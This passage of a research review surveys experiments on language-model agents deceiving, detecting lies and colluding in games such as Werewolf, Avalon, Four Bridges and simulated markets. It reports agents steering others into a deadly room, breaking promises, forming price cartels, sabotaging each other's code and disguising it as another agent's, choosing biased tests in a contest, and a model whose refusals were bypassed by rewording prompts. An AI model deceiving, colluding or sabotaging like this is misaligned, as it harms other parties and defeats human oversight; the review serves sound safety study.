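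When the models trusted a Werewolf, its true accusations raised their suspicion by 0.89 and its false ones by 0.97. The content of the accusations therefore did not help the models spot the false ones, though even a careful reader might have been unable to spot some of them.

Yang and colleagues showed each model its earlier rating before asking for the change, which may also have affected the size of the shifts by anchoring the model's answer. Their results for the closed models come from an experiment they call preliminary.

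Misplaced trust, unlike missing information or weak cues, could explain votes that are worse than chance, such as GPT-4o's in The Traitors. A group that follows a trusted traitor's accusations will keep voting for innocent players.

### Goals that leave little trace in speech

An agent's objective can also change without a noticeable change in how it talks. Fauchard and colleagues tested this in the game Werewolf by secretly giving one player an objective that was either self-preserving or hostile to its own team. They ran 30 games for each combination of objective, role and model, covering all four roles and four models (Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini). The Werewolves could not kill the altered player on the first night, so it always had a chance to take part in a discussion.

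A hostile player on the Village team significantly reduced the team's win rate in every role and with every model. The hostile Seer did the most damage, cutting the win rate by up to 57 percentage points. It typically reported some genuine findings to earn trust, then invented evidence against innocent players. This was effective because the other players had good reason to believe a Seer who had already been right.

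Self-preserving players on the Village team reduced its win rate by 13.75 points on average, though few of the individual differences were statistically significant. The Doctor's behaviour changed most clearly. With Gemma, an ordinary Doctor protected itself 15% of the time and a self-preserving one 70%.

Fauchard and colleagues then compared the altered players' private reasoning with their public statements. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used a program to sort the lists into three groups without using the objectives. The groups of private reasoning mostly matched the three objectives, except that the Werewolf's ordinary and self-preserving objectives were hard to tell apart because both require the Village to lose. Public statements by players with different objectives largely overlapped.

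Part of this contrast probably comes from agents repeating their instructions in private. One self-preserving player began its reasoning by stating that its sole objective was survival, and a program can easily group texts that contain such sentences. The neat grouping of the private texts is therefore weaker evidence of distinct strategies than it appears.

A Seer's public statements also contained some evidence of its objective. Across all models, an ordinary Seer revealed its role in 36% of its statements, compared with 22% for a hostile Seer and 20% for a self-preserving one. But this difference is little help to the other players, because a Seer who doesn't reveal its role looks like an ordinary Villager.

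Fauchard and colleagues also asked the other players twice a day whether anyone was a "Rogue", a player whose true objective differed from the one that came with its role. A Rogue was present, but for every model, role and objective, the players answered more than 90% of the time that there was none.

That question was hard because the prompt told players that a Werewolf hiding among the Villagers did not count as a Rogue, so they had to tell sabotage apart from ordinary deception and bad play. A cautious listener with weak evidence would also answer "none". But the altered players attracted about as many votes as ordinary ones, which suggests that the other players did not notice anything unusual.

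Altered objectives showed most clearly in votes and in the Doctor's choice of whom to protect, but the rules kept both secret from the other agents. If votes had been public, they could have noticed a Villager that repeatedly voted to save Werewolves, even if its statements sounded normal.

### The model or its position

Three of the explanations (missing information, weak cues and hidden goals) mainly concern the listener's position, and they would defeat even a perfect reasoner who saw only what the listener saw. The detection gap is therefore partly a result of how researchers assign roles. The same model may do better as a liar than as a listener because the liar knows the truth and the listener has to infer it. Improving the model would not remove the liar's advantage, but a Seer, public votes or a record of past actions could reduce it.

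The other three explanations concern the model itself: truth bias, too little practice with hostile speakers, and misplaced trust in a speaker. These tendencies could differ between models that read the same words. If they cause the gap, better training or a better prompt should narrow it without any change to the rules.

The ratings that Yang and colleagues collected before each accusation help separate the two kinds of explanation, because every model read the same set of games. Models with up to 4 billion parameters rated true Werewolves 0.80 points more suspicious than true Village players. The difference was about 1.3 points for open-weight models above 10 billion parameters and 2.01 for the leading closed models. The transcripts therefore contained evidence that the weaker models missed, so part of the detection gap comes from the models themselves. But a judge who knew the roles would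 have rated the two groups 6 points apart. Some of the remaining shortfall must come from the listener's position, because some Werewolves had not yet done anything to give themselves away.

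## Does lie detection improve as models do?

The detection gap widens only if lying improves faster than lie detection, so testing whether it widens requires measuring both skills in weaker and stronger models. Most of the recent experiments measure only detection. They suggest that newer and larger models detect lies better, at least when a lie leaves evidence that a listener can check, but they don't show whether lying is improving faster.

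### One liar among four scouts

In the lie-detection test that Anthropic published in August 2026, a Claude model acts as the listener. It makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which route to take. Its only information comes from four scouts, which are scripts, not models. Each scout reports part of the truth, such as the speed of one route, and the parts overlap, but one scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a source might be unreliable.

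The overlap makes the liar detectable, because a false report will eventually contradict an honest one. Suppose traffic moves at 40 km/h on the north road and 50 km/h on the south road. Two honest scouts report 40 for the north road, and the liar reports 80. (These numbers are invented.) Anthropic compared its listeners with two simple policies:

- **Trust everyone** averages all the reports. It puts the north road at 53 km/h and takes the wrong road.
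- **Learn who lies** ignores the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. It puts the north road at 40 km/h and takes the south road. It also ignores the liar's later reports, including those that no other scout can check.

As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two policies, and Anthropic found that the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios. Every listener faced the same kind of scripted liar, so the improvement must come from the listeners. Self-play cannot show this because the liar changes along with the listener.

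However, noticing contradictions is a narrower skill than detecting a capable liar. The script lies at the same rate whatever the listener does, but a capable liar could save its lies for facts that nobody else can check, explain away contradictions, or accuse an honest scout first. A listener could even do well without suspecting anyone. If it took the median of the three reports on the north road, it would get 40 km/h and choose correctly. Part of the improvement may therefore come from handling conflicting data better in general.

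### Groups that overlook the one who knows

Anthropic's experiment with groups of four agents, described earlier, tests for the opposite failure, ignoring a colleague who is right. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile. For example, four agents might have to choose between two job candidates, Ida and Omar. All four know the same three facts in Ida's favour, and each also knows one fact in Omar's favour that the others don't. Each agent therefore knows more facts in favour of Ida, but together they know four for Omar and three for Ida.

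After a discussion, a majority of agents voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, compared with 17–36% with other Claude models. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model, which gives a margin of error of at most 5 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The weaker groups did worse than a coin toss because the facts they shared favored the wrong option. Single agents with all the facts did well, so the groups failed at pooling the evidence rather than judging it.

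Human groups have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups talked much more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member knew, and were much less likely to find the right answer when the facts were spread among them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports consistent failures by groups of language models on such tasks and provides 65 tasks for further testing.

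Being more suspicious in general would help a model with the scouts, where the lone dissenter is a liar, but hurt it in the hidden profile task, where the lone dissenter may hold the decisive fact. Mythos 5 did well on both tasks, which suggests it was better at telling good sources from bad ones, not just more suspicious.

One way to tell them apart is to check whether the dissenter contradicts what others saw, as the lying scout does, or adds information the others could not have had. This works less well against a skilled liar, who can present a lie as private knowledge, as a Werewolf does when it falsely claims to be the Seer.

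In Four Bridges, one of four agents knows which room is deadly. Casey and colleagues found that the other agents' scepticism limited how much the informed agent helped them when it was honest. In one variation, the uninformed agents knew that one member of the group was informed, but not which one. They were less sceptical in these runs, and fewer of them entered the deadly room when the informed agent was honest. But the researchers also judged that the informed agent misled the others in more runs.

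### Two Werewolf studies with opposite winners

The Werewolves won 70% of games in WOLF, while the Village won about 71% of the ordinary games that Fauchard and colleagues ran with newer models. Both studies used the same eight roles, but they differed in too many other ways to conclude that newer models have caught up at detecting lies.

The models are the weakest part of the comparison between the two studies. Agarwal and colleagues do not name the model that played in WOLF. In the other study, all four models had very similar Village win rates, although Llama 3.3 70B dates from 2024 and Qwen 3.5 27B from 2026. If newer models helped the Village win, the Village should have won less often with Llama. Both studies also used self-play, so a better model strengthens both sides.

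Fauchard and colleagues also dropped ordinary games in which the first victim was the Seer or the Doctor, and dropping these games favours the Village. The Werewolves cannot know who holds these roles on the first night, so about a third of first victims should be the Seer or the Doctor. Even if the Village had lost every dropped game, it would still have won about 47% overall, so this choice explains only part of the difference.

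The rules of discussion may explain more. In WOLF, the players' running suspicion scores shaped their later decisions. Suspicion of the Seer averaged 57% before it revealed what it knew and 49% afterwards, so a Seer who kept quiet made the Village distrust its best source. Groups in WOLF also had about six speaking turns per vote, while the other study allowed eight. However, Fauchard and colleagues helped the Werewolves by letting one of them choose the victim alone, which avoids a failed kill when they disagree.

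The Game Arena experiments described earlier showed that small changes like these can matter a lot, so the contrast between WOLF and the later study is very weak evidence about progress in lie detection.

### Finding the liars in Avalon, round by round

A November 2026 experiment gives a better comparison because every model read the same games. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 250 games of simplified Avalon, each with three Good players and two Evil ones. Every round, a small team goes on a quest, and any Evil member can secretly make it fail. The players then discuss what happened. A game ends when one side wins three quests, so it lasts three to five rounds.

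A program set the teams, votes and quest results in these games, and language models then wrote the conversation, so no agents actually played them. The models followed tactics chosen from a list of 37, such as cherry-picking and reverse accusations, and each player had an assigned level of skill. The model under test takes the place of one Good player, the Investigator. After each round, it names which of the other four players it thinks are Evil.

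The table shows results for 25 games that Saad and colleagues kept out of training. Each round's score is an F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. Naming two players at random would score 0.50 on average, and naming all four would score 0.67. The last column gives the number of games in which the model's final answer named both Evil players and nobody else.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Games solved |
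|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 18 |

Every model did better in round 3 than in round 1, because the quests and discussions gave it more evidence. The four leading models then did worse in round 5, but only ten games lasted that long, so the drop may be due to chance. Across all 250 games, a player who relied only on quest results, and guessed when those left more than one possible pair, would find both Evil players about 32% of the time, so the models must have learned something from the conversations.

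Larger models were better detectors than the untrained Qwen3-8B, mostly because they caught a larger share of the liars. Over all rounds, 72% of Qwen3-8B's accusations were right, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 73%. But it caught only 35% of the Evil players, compared with 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it accused about one player per round when there were always two Evil players. The leading models could also reason before answering, while Qwen3-8B had its reasoning mode switched off.

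The ranking of the leading models is uncertain. With 25 games, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so even the difference between 72% (18 games) and 48% (12 games) could be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also had slightly different instructions, because it refused 16 of the games until the researchers reworded the phrases that mentioned its reasoning.

### What practice adds

After training, the small detector, Qwen3-8B, solved 18 games, up from 12 and as many as Claude Opus 5.5. It first learned to imitate worked examples of an Investigator's reasoning, then practised with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for naming the right players, among other things. The gain supports Anthropic's explanation that models miss lies partly because they have had little practice with dishonest speakers.

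A poorly designed reward can easily train a detector to accuse more players instead of judging them better. The original rewards gave partial credit to an answer that named too many players, and one version of the detector trained on these rewards accused almost three players per round. It caught 91% of the Evil players, but only 62% of its accusations were correct. After Saad and colleagues changed the rewards, the same version accused about two players per round, and 80% of its accusations were correct.

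Some of what the detector learned seems specific to conversations written by language models. Saad and colleagues also tested it on 20 games of Avalon that people had played. Its average F1 score over all rounds was 0.58, up from 0.43 before training, but it identified exactly the right pair in only 35% of games. The untrained model did so in 20% of games with the same prompt and 40% with a different one.

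Other small models also improved with training. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained several to work out hidden roles from transcripts. In Avalon, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in judging which side players were on rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 during training. In Werewolf, the same model improved most on the later days of a game, when it had more evidence to combine. Its F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third.

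When Zhang and colleagues rewarded models only for winning, the results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. They also trained models to influence votes, but success depended more on the exact reward and setting than it did when they trained models to read other players. These results weaken the idea that training naturally favours deception over detection. Which skill improves faster may depend on what developers reward.

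### Tools that read the liar's internals

An agent in a game can judge its peers only by what it sees them say and do. An operator may also be able to read a model's private reasoning or internal activity. Better tools for reading these could protect the operator without making agents better at catching each other's lies.

In *Did you lie?* (June 2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute measured how well four such tools caught lies by 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under prompts that led them either to lie or to be honest. All four tools worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

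This experiment varied the ability of the lying model. The tools caught more capable models more easily, perhaps because those models represent their own honesty more clearly internally. This is encouraging for operators, but because the experiment did not vary the listener's ability, it does not show whether more capable agents are better at judging their peers.

The tools did much worse on models that had learned to lie through training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to act on a secret and deny it when asked. One model's secret was that its user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, but it told the user it had no information about their gender. The researchers kept only responses in which the trained model's reasoning showed clear signs of the secret, so they had good evidence that the denials were lies.

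The table gives each tool's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it accepted. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Tool | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity when the model is asked if it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

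The Apollo probe still usually gave a lie a higher score than an honest answer, with an area under its ROC curve of 0.75. But the researchers had set its cut-off using ordinary text, and that cut-off no longer separated lies from honest answers.

The fourth tool, a language model that read the liar's private reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had selected for hidden beliefs that appeared in the reasoning. A model that kept such beliefs out of its reasoning would be harder to catch, though a later study, *Telling FIBS* (2026), reports that probes can catch deception that a model never puts into words.

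Cooney and colleagues conclude that current tools can contribute to an audit but cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a claim that there is at least a 95% chance that a model does not believe it has a certain harmful goal. None of the liars was trained to evade the tools, so a model under pressure to hide its lies could be even harder to catch. The improvement with capability also applies only to prompted lies, because the trained liars came from just two closely related models.

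### What a fair test would need

Two earlier studies rated lying and detection separately across many models, with conflicting results. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that reasoning models from early 2025 were better Impostors than other models but no better as Crewmates. In the Mafia games of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, models with higher general ability were better in both roles, but the villagers' ratings rose faster than the mafia's, which would mean that the gap between lying and detection shrinks as models improve.

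Team sizes could explain some of the disagreement. They favoured strong models' deception ratings in Among Us, as described earlier, but probably had the opposite effect in the Mafia games. There, five villagers running one model faced a single mafioso running another, so a model upgrade improved five players on the villagers' side but only one on the mafioso's.

A fair test would pair one speaker with one listener, both drawn from the same wide range of models from several companies. Every listener would judge the same speakers, some of them honest, so a listener could not score well by accusing everyone. The researchers would know which statements were false and, as Mirakhor did, record the listener's beliefs at fixed points in the conversation. Unlike Anthropic's scouts, speakers could adapt their lies to the listener's questions. Some trials would include a lone truth-teller whom the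 listener should believe.

The test should also measure how well models lie rather than how often, because a model that rarely lies may still be very convincing when it does. *DecepEval* (2026) found no single trend in how often models deceive when researchers give them a reason to. More capable models generally deceived less in tool-use tasks but slightly more in coding tasks.

With enough pairings of liars and listeners, researchers could rate each model's lying and detection on a shared scale and compare how fast each rises with general ability. Suppose the two ratings start equal, so that a liar fools a listener of the same generation half the time, and the next generation gains 120 Elo points at lying and 160 at detection. A new liar would then fool a new listener only 44% of the time, but it would fool an old listener 67% of the time. Operators who kept older agents in service would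 therefore face a growing risk even if detection was improving faster than lying.

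## Do agents deceive and collude without being told to?

A model that lies well endangers other agents only if it also lies in ordinary use. Most tests of lying skill cannot show whether it would, because the researchers told some of the agents to deceive, as Curvo did in The Traitors. In some other experiments, the scoring rules reward deception but the researchers never mention it. In others, the researchers offer agents a private channel, or give them conflicting tasks without telling them that other agents are involved. Agents deceived or colluded under all of these conditions, but how often varied greatly between models and changed with small differences in wording.

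### When the rules reward deception

In Four Bridges, four agents have 70 seconds to choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food and one is deadly, but only one agent knows which is deadly. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents sharing one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent in the deadly room loses a point. Casey and colleagues told every agent to maximise its score and said nothing about deception.

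These rules give the informed agent a small reason to keep quiet. If it warns the others and they all avoid the deadly room, four agents have to fit into three food rooms, so two must share and the average score is 1.5. If one of the others enters the deadly room instead, the other three can have a food room each and score 2. On average, the informed agent gains half a point and the victim loses 2.5.

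Each of eight models played the informed agent in 49 runs, always with three different models as the other players. The overall deception rate of 73%, which includes unhelpful silence, hides enormous differences between models:

| Informed agent | Deceptive | Mixed | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 8% | 2% |
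| GLM-5.2 | 78% | 10% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 24% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 10% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 2% | 92% |

In a mixed run, the informed agent gave some warning but also did something deceptive.

Many agents did more than stay silent. Claude Opus 5 suggested the deadly room to another agent in 90% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 82%. In one run, Opus 5 wrote privately that whoever took the room would die, "but that's not my problem". More capable models were not more honest. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, the most capable, deceived the most, while Terra, the second most capable, was nearly always honest.

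The prompt may have encouraged some of this secrecy. The informed agent learned the location from a private message and read in its instructions that the others did not know it had this information. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned that revealing what it knew might break the rules.

In the variation where every agent knew that one of them was informed, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, even though the scoring stayed the same. It dropped from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5, while Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 still deceived in most runs. The uninformed agents appeared to press harder for the information, and the researchers suspect this pressure caused much of the change.

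Under such pressure, informed agents could no longer keep quiet, and most told the truth rather than lie outright. However, the number of runs categorized as containing false statements rose from 1 to 42, and 28 of those were by Grok 4.6. In nearly all of these runs, the informed agent denied having the information. Most models were therefore willing to profit from the others' ignorance but much less willing to lie when asked directly.

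The promise games also reward deception. In the five-player Diner's Dilemma, everyone earns $3 if all five order the cheap dish as announced. A player who switches to the expensive dish earns $6.80 and cuts the others to $1.80 each. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues told nine models to maximise their payout, then sorted the models' broken promises by who would gain if everyone else kept their word.

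A model broke its promise in this way 73% of the time when it could gain without making the group worse off, and 38% of the time when its gain would make the group worse off. These two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so the gap is not clear evidence of concern for others. The share of promises broken ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers had assigned those promises. In *When Agents Lie*, agents made their own promises and broke between 0% and 98.6% of them, depending on the model and the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a promise in the Weakest Link game, where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so a player who promises effort and then holds back also lowers its own reward.

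How often an agent broke its promises could also change as it played more rounds. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round, but only 6% in the second and 12–28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% in every round. Shi and colleagues caution that such changes may reflect the model's sensitivity to the prompt rather than learning.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, compared agents with and without permission to lie. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini built up industry and military strength, drew on a shared environment and could attack their neighbours. Each turn, an agent could announce whom, if anyone, it would attack on the next turn. When the prompt did not mention lying, 44% of announcements turned out to be false, compared with 65% when the prompt allowed lying.

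Bhandary and colleagues conclude that agents lied without permission. The 44% is weak evidence for this because it includes every agent that changed its mind. An agent might call off an attack after its target grew stronger, for example, and the researchers did not compare announcements with private plans. The rise to 65% is better evidence of deliberate lying, since agents in both groups had similar reasons to change their plans. But that rise shows how agents behave when they have permission to lie.

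Most of the increase came from announcements in which an agent named one target and then attacked another. These rose from 17% to 34% of all announcements. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4–2% of announcements. When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, these broken promises became rarer, but the overall rate of false announcements barely changed.

### Offers of a secret advantage

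*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) offered agents a tool for colluding, which they could accept or refuse. The tool was either a private channel to one other player or strategic hints that only the pair would see. The standard offer described it as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, who could also refuse.

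Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The table shows how acceptance changed with the wording for the four models the researchers used through commercial services and for Qwen2.5-72B, the only open-weight model that refused the standard offer. Each cell gives the acceptance rate for the private channel, then for the hints.

| Model | Standard offer | Neutral wording | Ethical concerns raised | No instruction to maximise points |
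|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 3% / 0% | 68% / 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% / 98% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 16% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 49% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% / 0% | 58% / 90% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused the tools when the researchers called them unfair, but often accepted them when the description was neutral. Zeng and Rudzicz found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. This seriously weakens refusal as a safeguard, because someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to call the tools unfair.

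Accepting an unfair tool is weaker evidence that a model wants to collude. The ten models that accepted the unfair tools also accepted 95–100% of the fair tools that the researchers offered to every player, so they may just take whatever help is available. GPT-4.1, however, often acknowledged that a tool was unfair and accepted it for the advantage. Raising ethical concerns cut acceptance to 16% or less among the larger models, but three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time.

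Zeng and Rudzicz tested only four small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to see what agents did with the tools. In one of their games, Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, announce what they are and risk a challenge from the next player. When the researchers gave allies a private channel, the agents worked out their own pacts, sharing their hands and agreeing not to challenge each other. Their challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game.

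### A private channel with no suggested use

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a private channel without describing it as an advantage. Their agents also had a common goal. In one task, the agents divided up software jobs, and the group scored best when each agent took a job that suited it and no two took the same one. The researchers ran each task with only a public channel, then repeated it with the same task instructions and a private channel between two randomly chosen agents.

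The researchers measured harm to the group as regret, the difference between the best possible result and the actual one:

regret = *F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*)

Here *F* is the group's score, *x* is the set of choices the agents made and *x*\* is the best set available. If the best division of jobs is worth 100 points and the agents' division is worth 90, the regret is 10.

A group can also lose points through honest mistakes, so the researchers checked who came out ahead. They worked out how much more each agent could have scored by changing only its own choice. If the two agents with the private channel each missed out on 2 points, while the others missed out on 7 on average, the pair has an advantage of 5. A language model also rated the agents' messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

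Across 19 models, adding the private channel raised the average rating by 0.51, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, but the uncertainty range was −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no real effect. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, which Nakamura and colleagues report as most models showing a tendency to collude, but roughly half would show an increase by chance even if the channel did nothing.

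The change in the messages may also be partly innocent. Nakamura and colleagues give an example of unprompted collusion in which one agent claims a job, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates. A good colleague would do the same, though it would be better to tell everyone. The pair also had more chances to talk than the other agents, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

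In a follow-up with 50 repetitions, GPT-4.1-mini pairs did gain a statistically significant advantage from the channel. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because they had picked that model for its high first result.

An explicit instruction to maximise joint reward had a clearer effect, increasing the pair's advantage in 15 of the 19 models. Some agents still colluded only "on paper", planning together but then choosing actions that did not help them. Kimi K2 agents did this even when they chose first, before their rivals could take the best jobs. Such attempts were visible only in the messages, but someone who read the messages without checking the results would have overestimated the harm.

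The contrast with Liar's Bar suggests that the task matters as much as the channel. Players in Liar's Bar compete, so they benefit from an ally who never challenges their bluffs. In the job task, each agent's reward counts towards the group's score, so an agent that follows its instructions has little reason to turn against the others.

### Sellers that stop competing

Competition between sellers of the same product should push the price down to cost. Suppose three shops each buy a product for $10, and 120 customers always choose the cheapest shop. At a price of $16, each shop sells 40 units and earns $240. A shop that cuts its price to $15.99 wins all 120 customers and earns $718.80, while the others earn nothing. The shops keep undercutting each other until they all charge $10.01. Each then earns 40 cents, and cutting the price by another cent would leave it with no profit. Economists call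 this Bertrand competition.

The calculation changes when the shops compete repeatedly. Suppose the first price cut starts a price war that immediately lowers every shop's price to $10.01. The shop that made the cut earns $718.80 in the first round and 40 cents in each round after that. By the end of the third round it has $719.60, but it would have had $720 if everyone had stayed at $16. A shop that looks several rounds ahead can therefore earn more by keeping its price high, as long as it expects the others to do the same.

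Anthropic's simulated market had three to eight profit-maximising agents with identical wholesale costs. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on explicit minimum prices.

In the tacit collusion described earlier, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list, without communicating directly.

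The agreements on minimum prices are strong evidence of collusion, because the agents stated their purpose. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because competition can also produce them. In the example above, all three shops charge $16 when they collude and $10.01 when they compete fully. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how far prices stayed above cost, which Anthropic does not report. It also does not report how many markets it ran or which models took part.

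The result still shows that agents can form a cartel without anyone mentioning price-fixing, if profit is their only goal and they can see that competing will cost them all money. A useful follow-up would be to tell the agents to obey competition law and check whether this stops tacit as well as explicit collusion.

### Agents with incompatible tasks

In another Anthropic experiment, which had no game or score, three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. They worked on a shared machine, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

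All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, and some disguised their code as another agent's. The disguised code is the clearest example of unprompted active deception, because those agents created false evidence instead of just keeping quiet. The set-up made a conflict almost certain, but the agents could have stopped and asked a person what to do instead of sabotaging each other.

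Newer models were much better at ending the conflict peacefully. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never reached a settlement. In many of the truces, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions, not hostile intentions. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

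Mythos 5 had a high rate of truces, but in some episodes one agent sabotaged the others by locking them out, and only later reversed this and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative, and that they can take forceful action faster.

The truces could also involve manipulation. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the three programming languages, with the winner taking over the project. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result, which settled the dispute but meant abandoning their own users' instructions.

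### Role-play, reward and similarity

Models may deceive in Four Bridges because they see it as a game with nothing at stake. People who bluff at poker are not necessarily dishonest elsewhere. In one variation, Casey and colleagues told the informed agent that the deadly room would permanently eliminate anyone who entered. Only Claude Opus 5 changed its behaviour much. Its deception rate fell from 100% to 76%. The other models may not have cared about the victims, or may not have believed there were any.

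Casey and colleagues argue that agents that suspect they are being tested should deceive less, so the true rates could be higher than the measured rates. But an agent that believes it is playing a harmless game might deceive more than it would in real work. The conflict over the shared program is harder to dismiss as role-play, because the agents had an ordinary software task and nobody had given them rivals to beat.

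Reward is a better explanation for some of the models. Without the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the secret hints 14% of the time, down from 100%. DeepSeek-R1 also accepted them less often, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the eight open-weight models behaved much as before. The game's scoring rules were still in the prompt, so these models may have inferred that they should try to win.

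Reward cannot fully explain the deception, because behaviour sometimes changed while the payoffs stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90% of runs, but in none after the players learned that one of them was informed. Casey and colleagues also tested two ways of making Qwen3.6-27B more honest. The unmodified model deceived in 86% of runs, compared with 6% after honesty training and 0% after adjustments to its internal activity.

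The honest versions did worse in the game. The unmodified model had a food room to itself in 80% of runs, compared with 37% after honesty training and 27% with the strongest adjustment. Training a model mainly to win such games would therefore reward it for becoming less honest.

This fits Bengio's argument that training that rewards success can also teach deception. Anthropic also blamed training for the lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated business competition described earlier. If that is right, an agent can learn to collude from training that has nothing to do with collusion, and removing suggestive words from its prompt would not be enough to stop it from colluding.

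Copies of the same model behave similarly, which could explain why agents coordinate so easily. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game, 18 of 30 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. A seller has to guess whether its rivals will match a high price or undercut it. If those rivals are copies of the same model, it can often guess correctly by considering what it would do itself.

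But acting alike does not always help the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, so their earnings collapsed. Agents also don't need to be similar to deceive, since every run of Four Bridges involved four different models.

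Mixing models can make collusion harder. In the secret-tools experiment, GPT-4.1 always accepted the standard offer of hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of the offers led to an alliance. Running Anthropic's market with models from several companies as sellers would test whether mixing also hinders tacit price-matching, which doesn't require a partner to agree.

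When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in *When Agents Lie*, however, some treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding. This produced gaps in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An operator who mixes models to prevent cartels may therefore leave the more trusting ones open to exploitation.

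## What the simulations do and do not show about deployed agents

Games in which language model agents lie or form cartels are good evidence that deployed agents can do these things and some evidence that they tend to, but the games cannot show how often deployed agents will do them.

### Ability, tendency and rate

One clear case is enough to show that agents can do something. The agents running Anthropic's simulated shops agreed on minimum prices, so agents can form a cartel. A failure is weaker evidence that agents lack an ability, because a model that lies clumsily in one game may do better with a different prompt, as may its successor even with the original prompt.

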